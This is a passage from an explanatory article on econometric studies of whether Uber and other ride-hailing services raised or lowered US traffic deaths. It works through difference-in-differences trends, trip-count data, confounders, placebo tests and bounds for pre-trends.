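| Deaths per million in the Uber city minus deaths per million in the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Without a trend, the regression compares the average difference before the launch, 0, with the average after it, −1. The estimate is a reduction of one death per million, which is correct. With a trend, the regression has to fit a single slope to all six years. The difference is flat before the launch and falls by 1 a year after it, so the best-fitting slope is halfway between, at −0.5 a year. The middle of the second period comes three years after the middle of the first, so the trend alone predicts a fall of 1.5. The actual fall was only 1, so the estimated effect of Uber is:

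−1 − (−1.5) = +0.5

The regression estimates that Uber added half a death per million when it actually prevented one. If Uber had instead prevented one death per million in year 4, two in year 5 and three in year 6, the true average effect would be −2 and the estimate would be −0.5. The sign would be right, but the regression would attribute three quarters of the benefit to the trend.

Leaving out the trend can be just as misleading. Suppose deaths in the Uber city had been falling by 0.5 per million a year since year 1, and Uber had no effect. The regression without a trend would wrongly attribute a drop of 1.5 deaths per million to Uber. The regression with a trend would correctly give an estimate of zero.

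One solution is the variable that Dills and Mulholland added for months since launch. It lets the slope change at launch, so the years before launch determine the underlying trend. In the example, this would recover the true effect exactly. Barrios and colleagues object that the negative slope in Dills and Mulholland's results only means that an increase in crashes was slowing down. But if the variable counts months since launch, as Dills and Mulholland describe it, the monthly decreases add up and outweigh the initial rise within half a year.

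Barrios and colleagues' own results depend heavily on the trend once a service has been running for a few years. They estimated the change in fatal crashes separately by time since launch:

| Time since launch | No city trend | Straight-line trend | Quadratic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 quarters | +2.5% | +3.5% | +3.2% |
| 7–8 quarters | +1.9% | +3.9% | +3.0% |
| 11–12 quarters | 0.0% | +4.5% | +2.4% |
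| More than 12 quarters | −2.0% | +8.4% | +1.1% |

In the last row, only the 8.4% is statistically significant. The row is weak evidence about any long-run effect, because few places had ride-hailing for that long and they were not typical. But Barrios and colleagues write that the increase in crashes persists and seems to grow. It grows only in the estimates that include a straight-line trend, and without a trend it disappears within three years.

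The rise in the first six months is much less sensitive to this choice, but it is odd because few people use a service just after it launches. If ride-hailing causes crashes by adding traffic, the effect should start small and grow with the number of trips. An increase of 2.5% that appears almost at once and then shrinks looks more like the effect of something else that happened around the time of the launches.

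Barrios and colleagues also report that cities with and without ride-hailing showed no visible difference in trend before the launches. If so, adding a linear trend for each city should have barely changed the estimate, but it almost doubled it. Either the trends did differ, or the fitted lines absorbed part of what happened after the launches. Absorption is somewhat less likely in their sample because most launches came after 2013, so the years before launch largely determine each city's slope. But the lines start in 2001 and span a recession and a recovery. If deaths fell more in the launch cities during the recession and then rebounded more, the lines would project the fall forward, and the rebound would look like an effect of Uber.

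### Which deaths, which launches, which cities

Greenwood and Wattal counted only alcohol-related deaths, while Barrios and colleagues mainly counted all traffic deaths. This difference could explain only part of the disagreement, because Barrios and colleagues also looked at alcohol-related deaths separately and found no fall. Total deaths can rise even when alcohol-related deaths fall. For example, if 30% of deaths involve alcohol and these fall by 3.6%, a rise of about 6% in other deaths would raise the total by 3%.

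They suggest that some earlier studies found a reduction because of the error in the federal data before 2008, when drunk passengers and pedestrians could count as drinking drivers. Correcting the error made the recorded number of drinking drivers drop sharply across the country. The constants for each quarter do not fully remove this drop if it was larger in the cities that Uber later entered. It could easily have been, either because big cities have more drunk pedestrians or because one was added to the counts before taking logs. The figures for those cities before Uber arrived would then be too high, and Uber would seem to have reduced drunk driving. When Barrios and colleagues left out city trends, samples that began before 2008 showed a fall in alcohol-related crashes and samples that began later showed a rise.

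This explanation is convincing for studies with many years of data from before 2008. Barrios and colleagues mention one, by Frank Martin-Buck, that began in 2000. It can't explain Greenwood and Wattal's result, because their California data began in 2009. Barrios and colleagues accept this, and point instead to the small share of California towns that had UberX at the time of the study. They also discount Brazil and Kirk's 2016 study for using a negative binomial model "rather than a difference-in-differences setup", but that model makes the same comparison in percentage terms.

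The studies also disagree about when a place began to have the service. Barrios and colleagues date ride-hailing in San Francisco from 2010, but UberX did not arrive there until 2012. This difference affects only a few cities, because Uber Black, the earlier service, operated in very few. A more widespread problem is deciding which area a launch covers. Greenwood and Wattal treated every town in a county as served once Uber entered the county. Barrios and colleagues used only the cities that the companies named, so San Jose and Palo Alto, which had no launch dates of their own, were not counted as served when San Francisco was. Dills and Mulholland counted the central county of each service area as served, but not its neighbours unless they found a separate announcement. Counting served places as unserved usually pulls an estimate towards zero, so it may hide an effect but is unlikely to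 turn a fall into a rise.

City size doesn't resolve the conflict either. Barrios and colleagues note that the increase they found comes from large cities and from cities with heavy use of public transport, which many places in California lack. But Greenwood and Wattal found a decrease, and it was also strongest in large cities.

The final choice is whether to measure crashes as counts or rates. Barrios and colleagues' headline estimate, a 3% increase, used the log of crashes plus one. When they used crashes per 100,000 people instead, the increase was 0.22 crashes a quarter, or about 6% of the average rate. Weighting cities by population also gave about 6%, so the headline figure could reasonably have been twice as large.

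Among counties that Uber eventually entered, Dills and Mulholland found a 10% fall in alcohol-related crashes when they counted every county equally, but no fall when they gave larger counties more weight. Crash rates in small counties are extremely noisy. In a county of 1,000 people, a single fatal crash in a month produces a rate of 100 per 100,000, about 25 times the average monthly rate. An unweighted regression gives that county as much influence as Los Angeles.

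### City Observatory's objections

City Observatory, which publishes commentary on urban policy, criticised a 2018 draft of Barrios and colleagues' paper. In *Unsafe Uber?*, it disputes the 2020 version on four grounds.

The critique's first objection is that petrol prices fell steeply in late 2014, just as ride-hailing was spreading, and that people drove more as a result. The paper includes petrol prices in an appendix, although the critique says it leaves them out, and the estimated rise in crashes only falls from 3.6% to 3.4%. Cheap petrol may still have increased driving more in the cities that got Uber, and controlling for the local price doesn't rule that out.

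City Observatory also points out that between 2014 and 2016 deaths per mile driven rose by 7.7% in rural areas, where ride-hailing was rare, and by only 3.9% in urban ones. This is a good reason not to blame Uber for the national increase in deaths, and Barrios and colleagues agree that ride-hailing is unlikely to explain all of it. The comparison is weaker evidence against their estimate, because they argue that ride-hailing causes deaths partly by adding miles. If miles and deaths both rise by 2%, deaths per mile do not change.

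The third objection is about timing. City Observatory argued in 2018 that if ride-hailing causes crashes, the increase should be largest when people use it most, such as on Friday and Saturday nights. The 2020 version estimates the increase at 2.7% for Monday to Thursday, 3.5% for Friday to Sunday, 4.0% for all nights, and 2.5% for Friday and Saturday nights. City Observatory sees the low figure for weekend nights as a serious problem for the paper. Barrios and colleagues think it is low because ride-hailing takes some drunk drivers off the road at those times, which offsets part of the harm.

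We can't settle this from the figures, because adding one to the crash counts before taking logs distorts them too. Suppose crashes rise by 5% at all hours. In a city that averages two crashes a quarter, log(crashes + 1) rises by 0.033. If 0.5 of those crashes happen on weekend nights, the same measure for those nights rises by only 0.017. The effect on weekend nights would look about half as large, even though the percentage increase was the same.

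Barrios and colleagues have not answered the fourth objection. People use ride-hailing mostly in city centres and around airports, so any extra crashes it causes should appear there and not in outlying suburbs. Testing this requires the locations of both crashes and trips. Federal crash records include coordinates, but Uber and Lyft declined to give Barrios and colleagues any data on use. The researchers instead estimated use from how often people in each media market searched Google for "Uber", "Lyft" or "rideshare". Fatal crashes rose with the number of searches, but a media market can cover a whole metropolitan area, so the search data cannot show whether the crashes happened where people used ride-hailing.

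## Measuring use instead of availability

The Milken Institute's *Ridesharing and Public Health* also used Google searches for Uber and Lyft to estimate how much people rode, but it reached the opposite conclusion from Barrios and colleagues. It estimated that a 1% increase in searches saves 2.19 lives a month in the average metropolitan area. That estimate is too large to believe, since it would come to about 2,600 lives a year across 100 such areas.

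Anderson and Davis had better data because Uber gave them monthly trip counts, although its staff decided what to release. The counts cover trips that began in each US census tract from July 2012 to the end of 2016, excluding trips to or from airports. To hide the true numbers, Uber expressed every count relative to the count for one San Francisco tract in May 2015, and rounded anything below 0.05% of that level down to zero. It left out New York and Seattle because both cities publish ride counts, which would have revealed the scale. Lyft's trips are missing too, but Anderson and Davis estimate that its bookings were only 6% of Uber's in 2015 and 14% in 2016.

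Anderson and Davis take a weighted average of trips over all tracts within ten miles. A tract's own trips get a weight of 1, and trips from a tract r miles away get 0.25/r, or 0.25 at one mile and 0.025 at ten. They chose this rule because, if trips spread out evenly in all directions, the share that crosses a given tract is inversely proportional to distance. Slightly steeper or flatter weights gave similar results.

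These weights average out much of the neighbourhood detail. In a city with one tract per square mile, about 2πr tracts lie roughly r miles away, so each one-mile ring has a total weight of about 1.6. Ten rings have a combined weight of nearly 16, compared with 1 for the tract itself. The measure therefore depends mostly on how much people use Uber in that part of the city. Anderson and Davis say their study is best thought of as a comparison of cities or metropolitan areas.

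### What a launch date leaves out

Most researchers used launch dates because they had no access to ride data, as the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021) notes. To test how much this choice matters, Anderson and Davis regressed Uber activity on a launch-date measure, which explained only about 3% of the variation. The averages they report imply that a tenth of US tracts accounted for about 83% of Uber use.

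Ignoring these differences doesn't necessarily bias a launch-date estimate, but it makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose Uber launches in ten cities of equal size. Heavy use in one city cuts alcohol-related deaths by 6%, while light use in each of the other nine cuts them by 0.3%. On average, a launch cuts deaths by 0.87%. A launch-date study would estimate that average correctly with enough data, but in only ten cities, chance variation could easily hide it. With trip counts, researchers can look for the larger fall where people use Uber heavily.

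Trip counts also help researchers choose comparison cities. Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024) point out in *VancUber*, their study of Vancouver, that UberX or Lyft entered 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. By 2015, a launch-date study had to compare places like New York and Los Angeles with Buffalo and Iowa City. With trip counts, researchers can compare large cities with each other, because people in some of them took up the service much faster than in others.

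### Two measures, two sets of results

Anderson and Davis first ran the usual launch-date regression, with constants for each tract and month, on about 100 metropolitan areas. They then repeated it for the areas that Uber entered earliest. The outcome was whether a tract had a fatal crash in a given month. As percentages of the average, with 95% confidence intervals, their estimates are:

| Metropolitan areas | Alcohol-related fatal crashes | All fatal crashes |
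|---|---|---|
| All | −2.5% (−7% to +2%) | +0.6% (−2% to +3%) |
| First 50 entered | −3.7% (−10% to +3%) | −0.5% (−4% to +3%) |
| First 25 entered | −6.8% (−16% to +2%) | −1.9% (−8% to +4%) |
| First 10 entered | −6.7% (−16% to +2%) | +1.1% (−4% to +6%) |

None of the eight estimates is statistically significant, and Anderson and Davis call them "highly inconsistent". That description fits the estimates for all fatal crashes, which differ in sign, but all four estimates for alcohol-related crashes are negative.

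They then replaced the launch date with the trip-count measure:

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β·Trips_it + ε_it

Y_it is 100 if tract i had an alcohol-related fatal crash in month t and 0 otherwise, so β is in percentage points. α_i is a constant for each tract, and γ_t is a constant for each month. Anderson and Davis's main sample is the half of US tracts with the most Uber use by the end of the data. They scaled Trips_it so that 1 is the average level of Uber use in that sample in 2019.

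| Tracts included | Number of tracts | β | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Uber use | 44,808 | −0.038 | −4.8% (−8% to −2%) |
| Top half of US tracts | 36,780 | −0.043 | −6.1% (−9% to −3%) |
| Top quarter | 18,314 | −0.040 | −6.6% (−11% to −2%) |
| Top 15% | 10,965 | −0.039 | −7.0% (−12% to −2%) |
| Top 10% | 7,314 | −0.030 | −6.0% (−11% to −1%) |

All five estimates are significant, and they are much more alike than the launch-date estimates. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate samples, because each sample contains all the smaller ones. The top tenth of tracts, which account for most Uber use, are in every sample and probably have a large influence on every estimate.

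The two sets of results are consistent. The launch-date interval for alcohol-related crashes in all areas runs from a 7% fall to a 2% rise, which includes falls of 4.8% and 6.1%. Those two figures also apply to 2019 levels of use, which were far higher than in the years the data cover. Across all tracts with any Uber use, the trip-count measure averaged 0.119 from 2012 to 2016, including the months before Uber arrived. If Uber was operating in about half of those tract-months, the average after launch was about 0.24. The trip-count result then implies that a launch lowered the monthly probability of an alcohol-related fatal crash by about 0.038 × 0.24, or 0.009 percentage points. The launch-date estimate has a standard error of 0.020, more than twice that effect, so it was very likely to be statistically insignificant even if the trip-count result is exactly right.

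The same reasoning applies to Brazil and Kirk's follow-up study. A fall of 0.009 points is about 1% of the average, which is within their interval for alcohol-involved deaths, from a 5% fall to a 6% rise. The trip counts are harder to reconcile with the increase that Barrios and colleagues found, because treating all launches alike makes an estimate less precise but does not by itself turn a fall in deaths into a rise.

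### From −0.043 to 214 lives

Anderson and Davis convert their main estimate into lives saved in 2019 by multiplying four numbers:

0.00043 × 36,780 × 12 × 1.13 ≈ 214

The monthly probability of an alcohol-related fatal crash in a tract falls by 0.043 percentage points, or 0.00043. Multiplying this by the number of tracts gives about 16 fewer fatal crashes a month, or 190 a year. An average of 1.13 people die in a tract in a month with a fatal crash, so this amounts to 214 fewer deaths a year. The same calculation for the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about 100 to 330.

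A similar calculation for all fatal crashes starts from a coefficient of −0.099 and gives 494 lives. The regression that produced this coefficient has a separate constant for each state in each month, to remove the effects of anything that changed across a whole state, such as a new alcohol tax.

The working paper's abstract describes these results as reductions of 6.1% in "US alcohol-related traffic fatalities" and 4.0% in total US traffic deaths, but the percentages apply only to the tracts in the main sample. About 10,000 people a year died in alcohol-related crashes nationwide over the study period. The 214 lives are equal to about 2% of that number, and the 494 lives to about 1.4% of all US traffic deaths.

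The figure of 214 is also a projection, since the data end in 2016. In the main sample, use averaged 0.145 over the study period, about a seventh of the 2019 level. At 0.145, the estimated fall in alcohol-related crashes is 0.9%. Anderson and Davis point out that some tracts had already reached the 2019 average by 2016, so the projection stays within the range they observed. But they assume that each additional ride prevents as many deaths as the ones before it. Later growth would have saved fewer lives than they calculated if the people most likely to drive drunk were among the first to switch, and could have saved more if the first users were cautious people who would have taken a taxi anyway.

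Most of the estimated benefit comes from places with heavy use. When Anderson and Davis repeat the calculation for only the quarter of tracts with the heaviest use, they estimate that 189 lives were saved.

A rough check suggests that the estimate of 214 prevented deaths is not implausibly large. Anderson and Davis estimate that US riders outside New York and Seattle spent $24.7 billion on Uber in 2019. At $15 a ride, the price they assume for New York, that is about 1.6 billion rides. Graves's figures of nearly 10,000 deaths and 121 million episodes of drunk driving a year work out to one death for about every 12,000 episodes. To prevent 214 deaths, Uber would have had to replace about 2.6 million drunk drives, or one for every 600 rides. That seems possible even if very few passengers would otherwise have driven drunk. The check ignores any deaths that the other rides caused.

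### What changed in the published version

Anderson and Davis published the paper in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* as "Uber and Traffic Fatalities". The title no longer mentions alcohol, and the abstract gives a figure only for all traffic deaths. The abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted gives this figure as 5.4% but, unlike the working paper's abstract, does not present it as national. Hall's review of the field, *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026), gives the published estimate as 5.2%. The Colorado Department of Transportation, repeating Uber's summary, equates the 5.2% with 627 lives saved in 2019.

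The estimated value of the lives saved rose accordingly. The working paper used the US Department of Transportation's figure of $10.9 million per life, which gives $2.3 billion a year for 214 lives and $5.4 billion for 494. The published abstract gives $6.8 billion, which matches 627 lives at the same value per life.

The estimated reduction in all deaths therefore rose by 27% between the two versions. MADD's announcement still attributes about 214 of the 627 lives saved to less drunk driving. If that is right, the whole increase comes from crashes without recorded alcohol, where the estimate grew from 280 to 413 lives saved. Anderson and Davis suggest that the police may have missed alcohol in some of these crashes, and that Uber drivers may be safer than the drivers they replace.

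### Nobody assigns rides at random

Hall cites the trip data to show what more detailed data can add. But trip counts are subject to some confounding that launch dates avoid. Uber chooses a launch date once, while riders decide every month how much to use the service, and many of their reasons also affect drunk driving.

Suppose the police in one city start stopping more drivers late at night. Some people who used to drive home drunk now call an Uber, and others stay in. Uber trips rise, deaths fall, and the regression attributes the whole reduction to Uber, although the police caused it. The crackdown would not change a measure based on Uber's launch date. The constants for each state and month remove the effect of a statewide crackdown, but not of one in a single city.

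Changes within a neighbourhood can also bias the estimate. New bars would hide some of the benefit, as existing nightlife does in comparisons between places. Rising incomes bring more Uber trips, but wealthier residents may also drive newer, safer cars, and the estimate would wrongly attribute the resulting drop in deaths to Uber. Anderson and Davis assume that, after accounting for fixed differences between tracts and changes common to all of them, growth in Uber use is unrelated to anything else that changes alcohol-related deaths. They support this assumption with placebo tests on the years before Uber existed and separate estimates for daytime crashes.

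### Comparing heavy use with light use

Even if use were unrelated to every other influence on deaths, the trip-count regression would still depend on the assumption that ride-hailing has similar effects in places with heavy and light use. That assumption may not hold, and it matters because Anderson and Davis dropped the tracts that Uber never reached, so much of their evidence comes from comparing those places.

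Suppose deaths would have stayed constant everywhere without ride-hailing, so that parallel trends holds perfectly, and that the service then arrives in some tracts:

| Tracts | Rides per resident | Change in deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved | 0 | 0 |
| Light use | 1 | +0.3 |
| Heavy use | 2 | +0.1 |

Ride-hailing increases deaths in both kinds of served tract. The increase is smaller where use is heavy, perhaps because those tracts are in city centres where traffic is slow. But a regression on the served tracts alone gives 0.2 fewer deaths for each additional ride per resident, so a company could report that its service saves more lives as more people use it.

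Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show that a comparison like this has two parts:

heavy − light = effect of the extra rides in heavy-use tracts + difference between the two groups in the effect of light use

If each ride per resident adds 0.05 deaths per million in the heavy-use tracts, the extra rides there add 0.05 deaths per million. Light use would also have added 0.05 in those tracts, compared with 0.3 in the light-use tracts, a difference of −0.25. The two terms sum to −0.2. Callaway and colleagues call the −0.25 term selection bias. Assuming ordinary parallel trends does not remove it, because that assumption only concerns what would have happened with no service.

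To interpret the comparison as the effect of additional rides, they propose a "strong" parallel trends assumption. For every level of use, the average change in the places that had that level must equal the average change there would have been across all places if they had all had it. This fails in the example because deaths rose by 0.3 in the light-use tracts, but would have risen by less on average if every tract had had light use. Researchers cannot test this assumption by checking trends before launch, because nobody was using the service then and those trends don't show how different places respond to it.

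The mix of served and unserved places in the sample matters too. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that in a simple before-and-after comparison, the coefficient on use is a weighted average:

β = λ × (slope among served places) + (1 − λ) × (served − unserved) / μ

λ = V / (V + ρμ²)

μ and V are the mean and variance of use among the served places, and ρ is the unserved share of the sample. Without unserved tracts, ρ is 0 and λ is 1, so the coefficient is just the slope among served tracts. In the example, with equal numbers of light-use and heavy-use tracts, that is −0.2. Now add as many unserved tracts as served ones. The mean use among served tracts is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so λ falls to 0.18. Deaths rose by an average of 0.2 more in served tracts than in unserved ones, and β becomes +0.07. Ride-hailing has the same effects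 as before, but the estimate has changed from a benefit to a harm.

Anderson and Davis's regression is less exposed to this problem than the example. Uber reached their tracts at different times, so they also compare tracts that had it with tracts that did not have it yet. Their four launch-date estimates rely on that comparison. For alcohol-related crashes, all four are negative, which suggests a reduction, but they are imprecise. For all fatal crashes, two of the four are positive, so the 4.0% fall in total deaths depends more heavily on the assumption that places with heavy and light use respond to ride-hailing in the same way.

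## Confounding, and the tests that can expose it

Ride-hailing spread while phones, jobs, cars and policing were also changing. If any of these changed more in the places where ride-hailing grew, a study can mistake its effect on deaths for an effect of ride-hailing. The error is roughly:

bias = effect of the confounder on deaths × extra change in the confounder where ride-hailing grew

Suppose every 10-point rise in smartphone ownership adds 2% to traffic deaths, because people look at their phones while driving. If ownership rose by 5 points more in launch cities than in comparison cities, deaths there would rise by an extra 1%, and the study's estimate of Uber's effect would wrongly include that increase.

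| Confounder | Likely link with ride-hailing | Effect on deaths | Ride-hailing looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone use at the wheel | Grew faster where people took up apps | More | Too dangerous |
| Recovery from the recession | Faster in launch cities | More | Too dangerous |
| Population growth | Faster in launch cities | More | Too dangerous |
| Police crackdowns on drunk driving | Push drinkers to book a ride | Fewer | Too safe |
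| Safer cars | Wealthier areas use Uber more and replace cars sooner | Fewer | Too safe |
| Higher alcohol prices | Could go either way | Fewer | Either |

Alcohol prices can bias the estimated effect of ride-hailing in either direction, depending on how a study measures ride-hailing. If a state raises its alcohol tax just as Uber launches, a study based on launch dates will attribute the resulting fall in deaths to Uber. But higher prices may also keep people at home, which reduces both Uber trips and drunk driving. A study based on trip counts would then find fewer deaths when people take fewer trips, making Uber appear to increase deaths.

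Population growth is the easiest of the six to handle, since researchers can divide deaths by the number of residents. Anderson and Davis instead measure whether a tract had a fatal crash, so their estimate understates any benefit if the tracts with the most Uber use also gained the most residents.

### Controls and state-by-month effects

Researchers can include a confounder in the regression if they have data on it. Barrios and colleagues used data on the local mobile phone industry and Google searches for smartphone terms to control for smartphones, and still found an increase in fatal crashes. But neither measures how often people use their phones while driving. If these proxies captured 60% of the difference in that behavior between launch cities and the rest, about 40% of the bias would remain.

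Anderson and Davis tested whether state policy explains the fall in alcohol-related crashes by adding separate constants for each state and month, as they did for all crashes. These constants remove statewide influences, including unmeasured ones. Alcohol taxes, drunk-driving penalties and highway patrols mostly vary by state, so if these policies had produced the result, the estimate should have moved towards zero. But the estimated fall in the monthly probability of an alcohol-related fatal crash grew from 0.043 to 0.049 percentage points in the main sample. In the quarter of tracts with the heaviest use, it hardly changed, from 0.040 to 0.039.

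That is good evidence against state policy as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences within a state, such as a faster recovery in San Francisco than in Fresno.

### Testing for an effect before Uber existed

A placebo test applies the same analysis where no effect should exist. Anderson and Davis moved their Uber data back in time by seven years, and then by twelve, and tested whether the later growth in trips "predicted" fatal crashes before the app existed. If it did, those tracts must already have been on a different path. In percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, the placebo estimates are:

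| Period and tracts | Alcohol-related fatal crashes | All fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009, main sample | +0.009 (−0.030 to +0.048) | +0.053 (−0.008 to +0.114) |
| 2005–2009, heaviest-use quarter | +0.025 (−0.008 to +0.058) | +0.056 (+0.003 to +0.109) |
| 2001–2004, main sample | −0.024 (−0.098 to +0.050) | −0.057 (−0.163 to +0.049) |
| 2001–2004, heaviest-use quarter | −0.019 (−0.103 to +0.065) | −0.020 (−0.134 to +0.094) |

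Only the +0.056 is statistically significant, and barely. Anderson and Davis ran 12 placebo tests, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance 46% of the time. The result is no longer significant after they adjust for the number of tests. They still concede that their estimates for all deaths may be slightly less robust than those for alcohol-related deaths. The positive sign is reassuring, though, because it means that the places that later used Uber most were doing worse on fatal crashes relative to other tracts. If that had continued, it would have hidden part of any benefit.

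The intervals are more informative than the lack of significance. For alcohol-related crashes in the main sample, the 2005–2009 test rules out a spurious effect as large as the real estimate of −0.043, but not one of −0.030, which is 70% as large. The 2001–2004 test cannot rule out a spurious effect twice as large as the real estimate.

A placebo test on earlier years also cannot detect a confounder that arrived at the same time as Uber. *Ridesharing and External-Cause Mortality* (Lennon, Saenz and Teltser, 2024) links the arrival of UberX to a rise of about 10% in deaths from external causes among people aged 18 to 45, mainly deaths related to alcohol and drugs. Event studies and placebo analyses, among other checks, support a causal interpretation. But the synthetic opioid fentanyl was spreading unevenly across the United States in the same years. If it reached the counties with UberX sooner,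 it could produce a similar pattern, and a placebo test on data from before fentanyl arrived would not detect the problem.

### Daytime crashes as a comparison

Safer cars and better trauma care should prevent deaths both day and night. About 75% of the alcohol-related deaths in Anderson and Davis's sample occur between 8 pm and 6 am, so if Uber saves lives by replacing drunk drivers, deaths should fall at night and change little during the day.

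Anderson and Davis estimate that the probability of an alcohol-related fatal crash between 8 am and 5 pm fell by 0.005 points in the main sample (standard error 0.003). For all fatal crashes in those hours, the estimated fall is 0.010 points (standard error 0.015). In the quarter of tracts with the heaviest use, the estimated changes are +0.001 points for alcohol-related fatal crashes and −0.001 for all fatal crashes. None of the four estimates is statistically significant.

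They then used the daytime figures as a second comparison group, a method called triple differences. It subtracts the change in daytime crashes from the change at other hours, and compares the result between tracts where Uber use grew by different amounts:

Y_itd = β·(Trips_it × Night_d) + γ_it + φ_id + δ_td + α_std + ε_itd

Y_itd is 100 if tract i had an alcohol-related fatal crash in month t during time of day d, and 0 otherwise. Night_d is 0 from 8 am to 5 pm and 1 at all other hours. The important addition is γ_it, a separate constant for each tract in each month. It removes anything that changes the daytime and night-time probabilities by the same amount. The constants φ_id let each tract have its own usual gap between day and night, δ_td let that gap change nationally from month to month, and α_std let it change differently in each state.

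The estimate of β is −0.038 (standard error 0.016) in the main sample and −0.042 (standard error 0.011) in the heaviest-use quarter. For all fatal crashes, the corresponding estimates are −0.078 and −0.088, and all four estimates are statistically significant.

In the main sample, this support is weaker than it seems. Daytime drunk-driving crashes are so rare that a fall of 0.005 points is 6% of their average, close to the 7% fall over the whole day estimated with the same state-by-month constants. Suppose Uber had no effect, and safer cars cut alcohol-related fatal crashes by 7% at all hours. The daytime probability would fall by 0.006 points, from an average of 0.083, and the probability at other hours would fall by 0.044, from about 0.62. The triple difference would be −0.038, the same as Anderson and Davis found. Their method removes a confounder that prevents the same number of crashes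 by day and night, but not one that prevents the same percentage.

The heaviest-use tracts are harder to explain this way. A uniform percentage fall there would have reduced the daytime probability of an alcohol-related fatal crash by 0.004 points, but the estimate is a rise of 0.001 (standard error 0.002). For all fatal crashes, the daytime fall would have been about 0.025 points, compared with an estimated 0.001 (standard error 0.011). The daytime test therefore counts in Uber's favour, mainly because of the tracts where people used it most.

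Anderson and Davis also write that the effects concentrate at night and on weekends. The number of crashes falls more at night because more crashes happen then, but the percentage fall is no larger, at 5.1% between 8 pm and 6 am compared with 6.1% for the whole day.

Daytime crashes are a valid comparison only if Uber has no effect on them. If Uber added 0.01 points by day through extra traffic and removed 0.02 at night, the triple difference would be −0.03, which overstates the benefit at night and doesn't show the harm by day. The method also fails to remove the effect of anything else that mainly affects nights, such as a new night bus. None of the tests so far would rule out a city police crackdown on drunk drivers in 2014, since it is local, began after Uber arrived and mostly prevents deaths at night.

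### Why a flat line before launch proves little

An event study estimates a separate effect for each period before and after launch:

Y_ct = α_c + γ_t + Σ β_k·D_kct + ε_ct

D_kct is 1 if city c is k years from its launch in year t, and 0 otherwise. Researchers leave out the year before launch, k = −1, so every β_k measures the change from that year relative to the comparison cities. They then plot the coefficients. If those from before the launch are close to zero, the groups were moving in parallel, which most readers take as support for the comparison after launch.

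The comparison cities are essential because most launches came after 2013 and traffic deaths were rising nationally by 2015. Barrios and colleagues begin with a plot of the launch cities alone, in which average crashes turn sharply upward when ride-hailing arrives. Given the national rise, this plot would show an upturn even if ride-hailing had no effect.

Roth (2022) shows in *Pretest with Caution* that a flat line before launch can be misleading, even with comparison cities. A test for earlier trends can have low statistical power, so it will often miss a real trend. Suppose deaths in the launch cities are falling by 2% a year relative to the others for reasons unrelated to Uber, and each yearly estimate has a standard error of 2 points. A test on one earlier year would detect the trend only about 17% of the time. By the third year of service, the same trend would have produced a spurious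 fall of 6%, as large as the effect Anderson and Davis estimate for alcohol-related crashes.

Roth searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with event-study plots, of which 12 had usable data and met the other criteria. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line trend would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. Such a trend would often bias the average estimate by about as much as the effect the paper reported. Even with a smaller trend, which the test would detect half the time, the bias in the worst case exceeded the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

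Passing the test can also make the bias worse. Suppose deaths in the launch cities are already falling and Uber has no effect on them. The test is most likely to miss this trend if deaths happen to be unusually high in the year before launch, because the earlier decline then looks smaller. That year is also the baseline for later years, so the same high count makes the fall after launch look larger. For trends that the test would catch half the time, keeping only results that pass added up to 48% to the bias in the average effect, and up to 103% in the first period after launch. It made the bias worse in 10 of the 12 papers.

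These figures assume straight-line trends, and Roth points out that journals may favour papers whose tests were too weak to find a problem. Passing a test is still some evidence against a false finding. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a moderately strong trend produced a false finding of an effect 72% of the time. Among simulated studies that passed the test for earlier trends, the rate fell to 25%, still five times the nominal 5%.

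More years of data before treatment help because they give any difference in trends longer to appear. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues that ten periods before treatment are better than a shorter run, partly for this reason. Distant years are less useful if the suspected confounder is recent. A flat line from 2005 to 2010 is weak evidence on whether Uber chose cities whose nightlife began to boom in 2013.

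*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) proposes that researchers decide in advance how large an earlier difference in trends they could tolerate, then test whether the difference is within that limit rather than whether it is exactly zero. The confidence intervals then account for the study having passed the test, but they still depend on an assumption about how the earlier differences carry over to the years after launch.

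### Bounding the answer when trends may diverge

A study that fails the test may still contain useful information, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) point out in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, therefore replace the assumption of parallel trends with a limit on how far the trends could diverge. Researchers cannot observe this divergence after launch, but they can estimate it for earlier years. One version assumes that, without the launch, the gap between the groups would have shifted from one period to the next by at most M̄ times its largest shift before the launch date. The researcher chooses M̄.

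In the worked example of difference-in-differences, the service appeared to prevent 0.5 deaths per million. Suppose the gap between the two groups of cities had never shifted by more than 0.2 from one year to the next before launch. With M̄ = 1, the difference in trends in the first year of service is somewhere between −0.2 and +0.2, so:

−0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 ≤ treatment effect ≤ −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3

With M̄ = 2, the range is −0.9 to −0.1, and at M̄ = 2.5 it reaches zero. The conclusion that the service reduced deaths therefore holds unless the trends diverged more than 2.5 times as fast as they ever had before. The range also widens over time because the shifts can accumulate. If the estimate is still −0.5 in the third year, the effect could be from −1.1 to +0.1 even with M̄ = 1.

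Another version, suited to gradual changes such as the spread of safer cars, limits how much the slope of the difference in trends can change from one period to the next. If the launch cities had been improving by a steady 0.2 a year relative to the others, extending that trend gives an effect of −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. If the slope may change by up to 0.1, the effect is between −0.4 and −0.2.

These ranges don't account for chance. Researchers know the earlier shifts only imprecisely, so Rambachan and Roth widen the intervals. Their software, *HonestDiD*, does the calculation. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies it to the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated gain in insurance coverage is 6.18 percentage points, which can no longer be distinguished from zero at an M̄ between 1.5 and 2.

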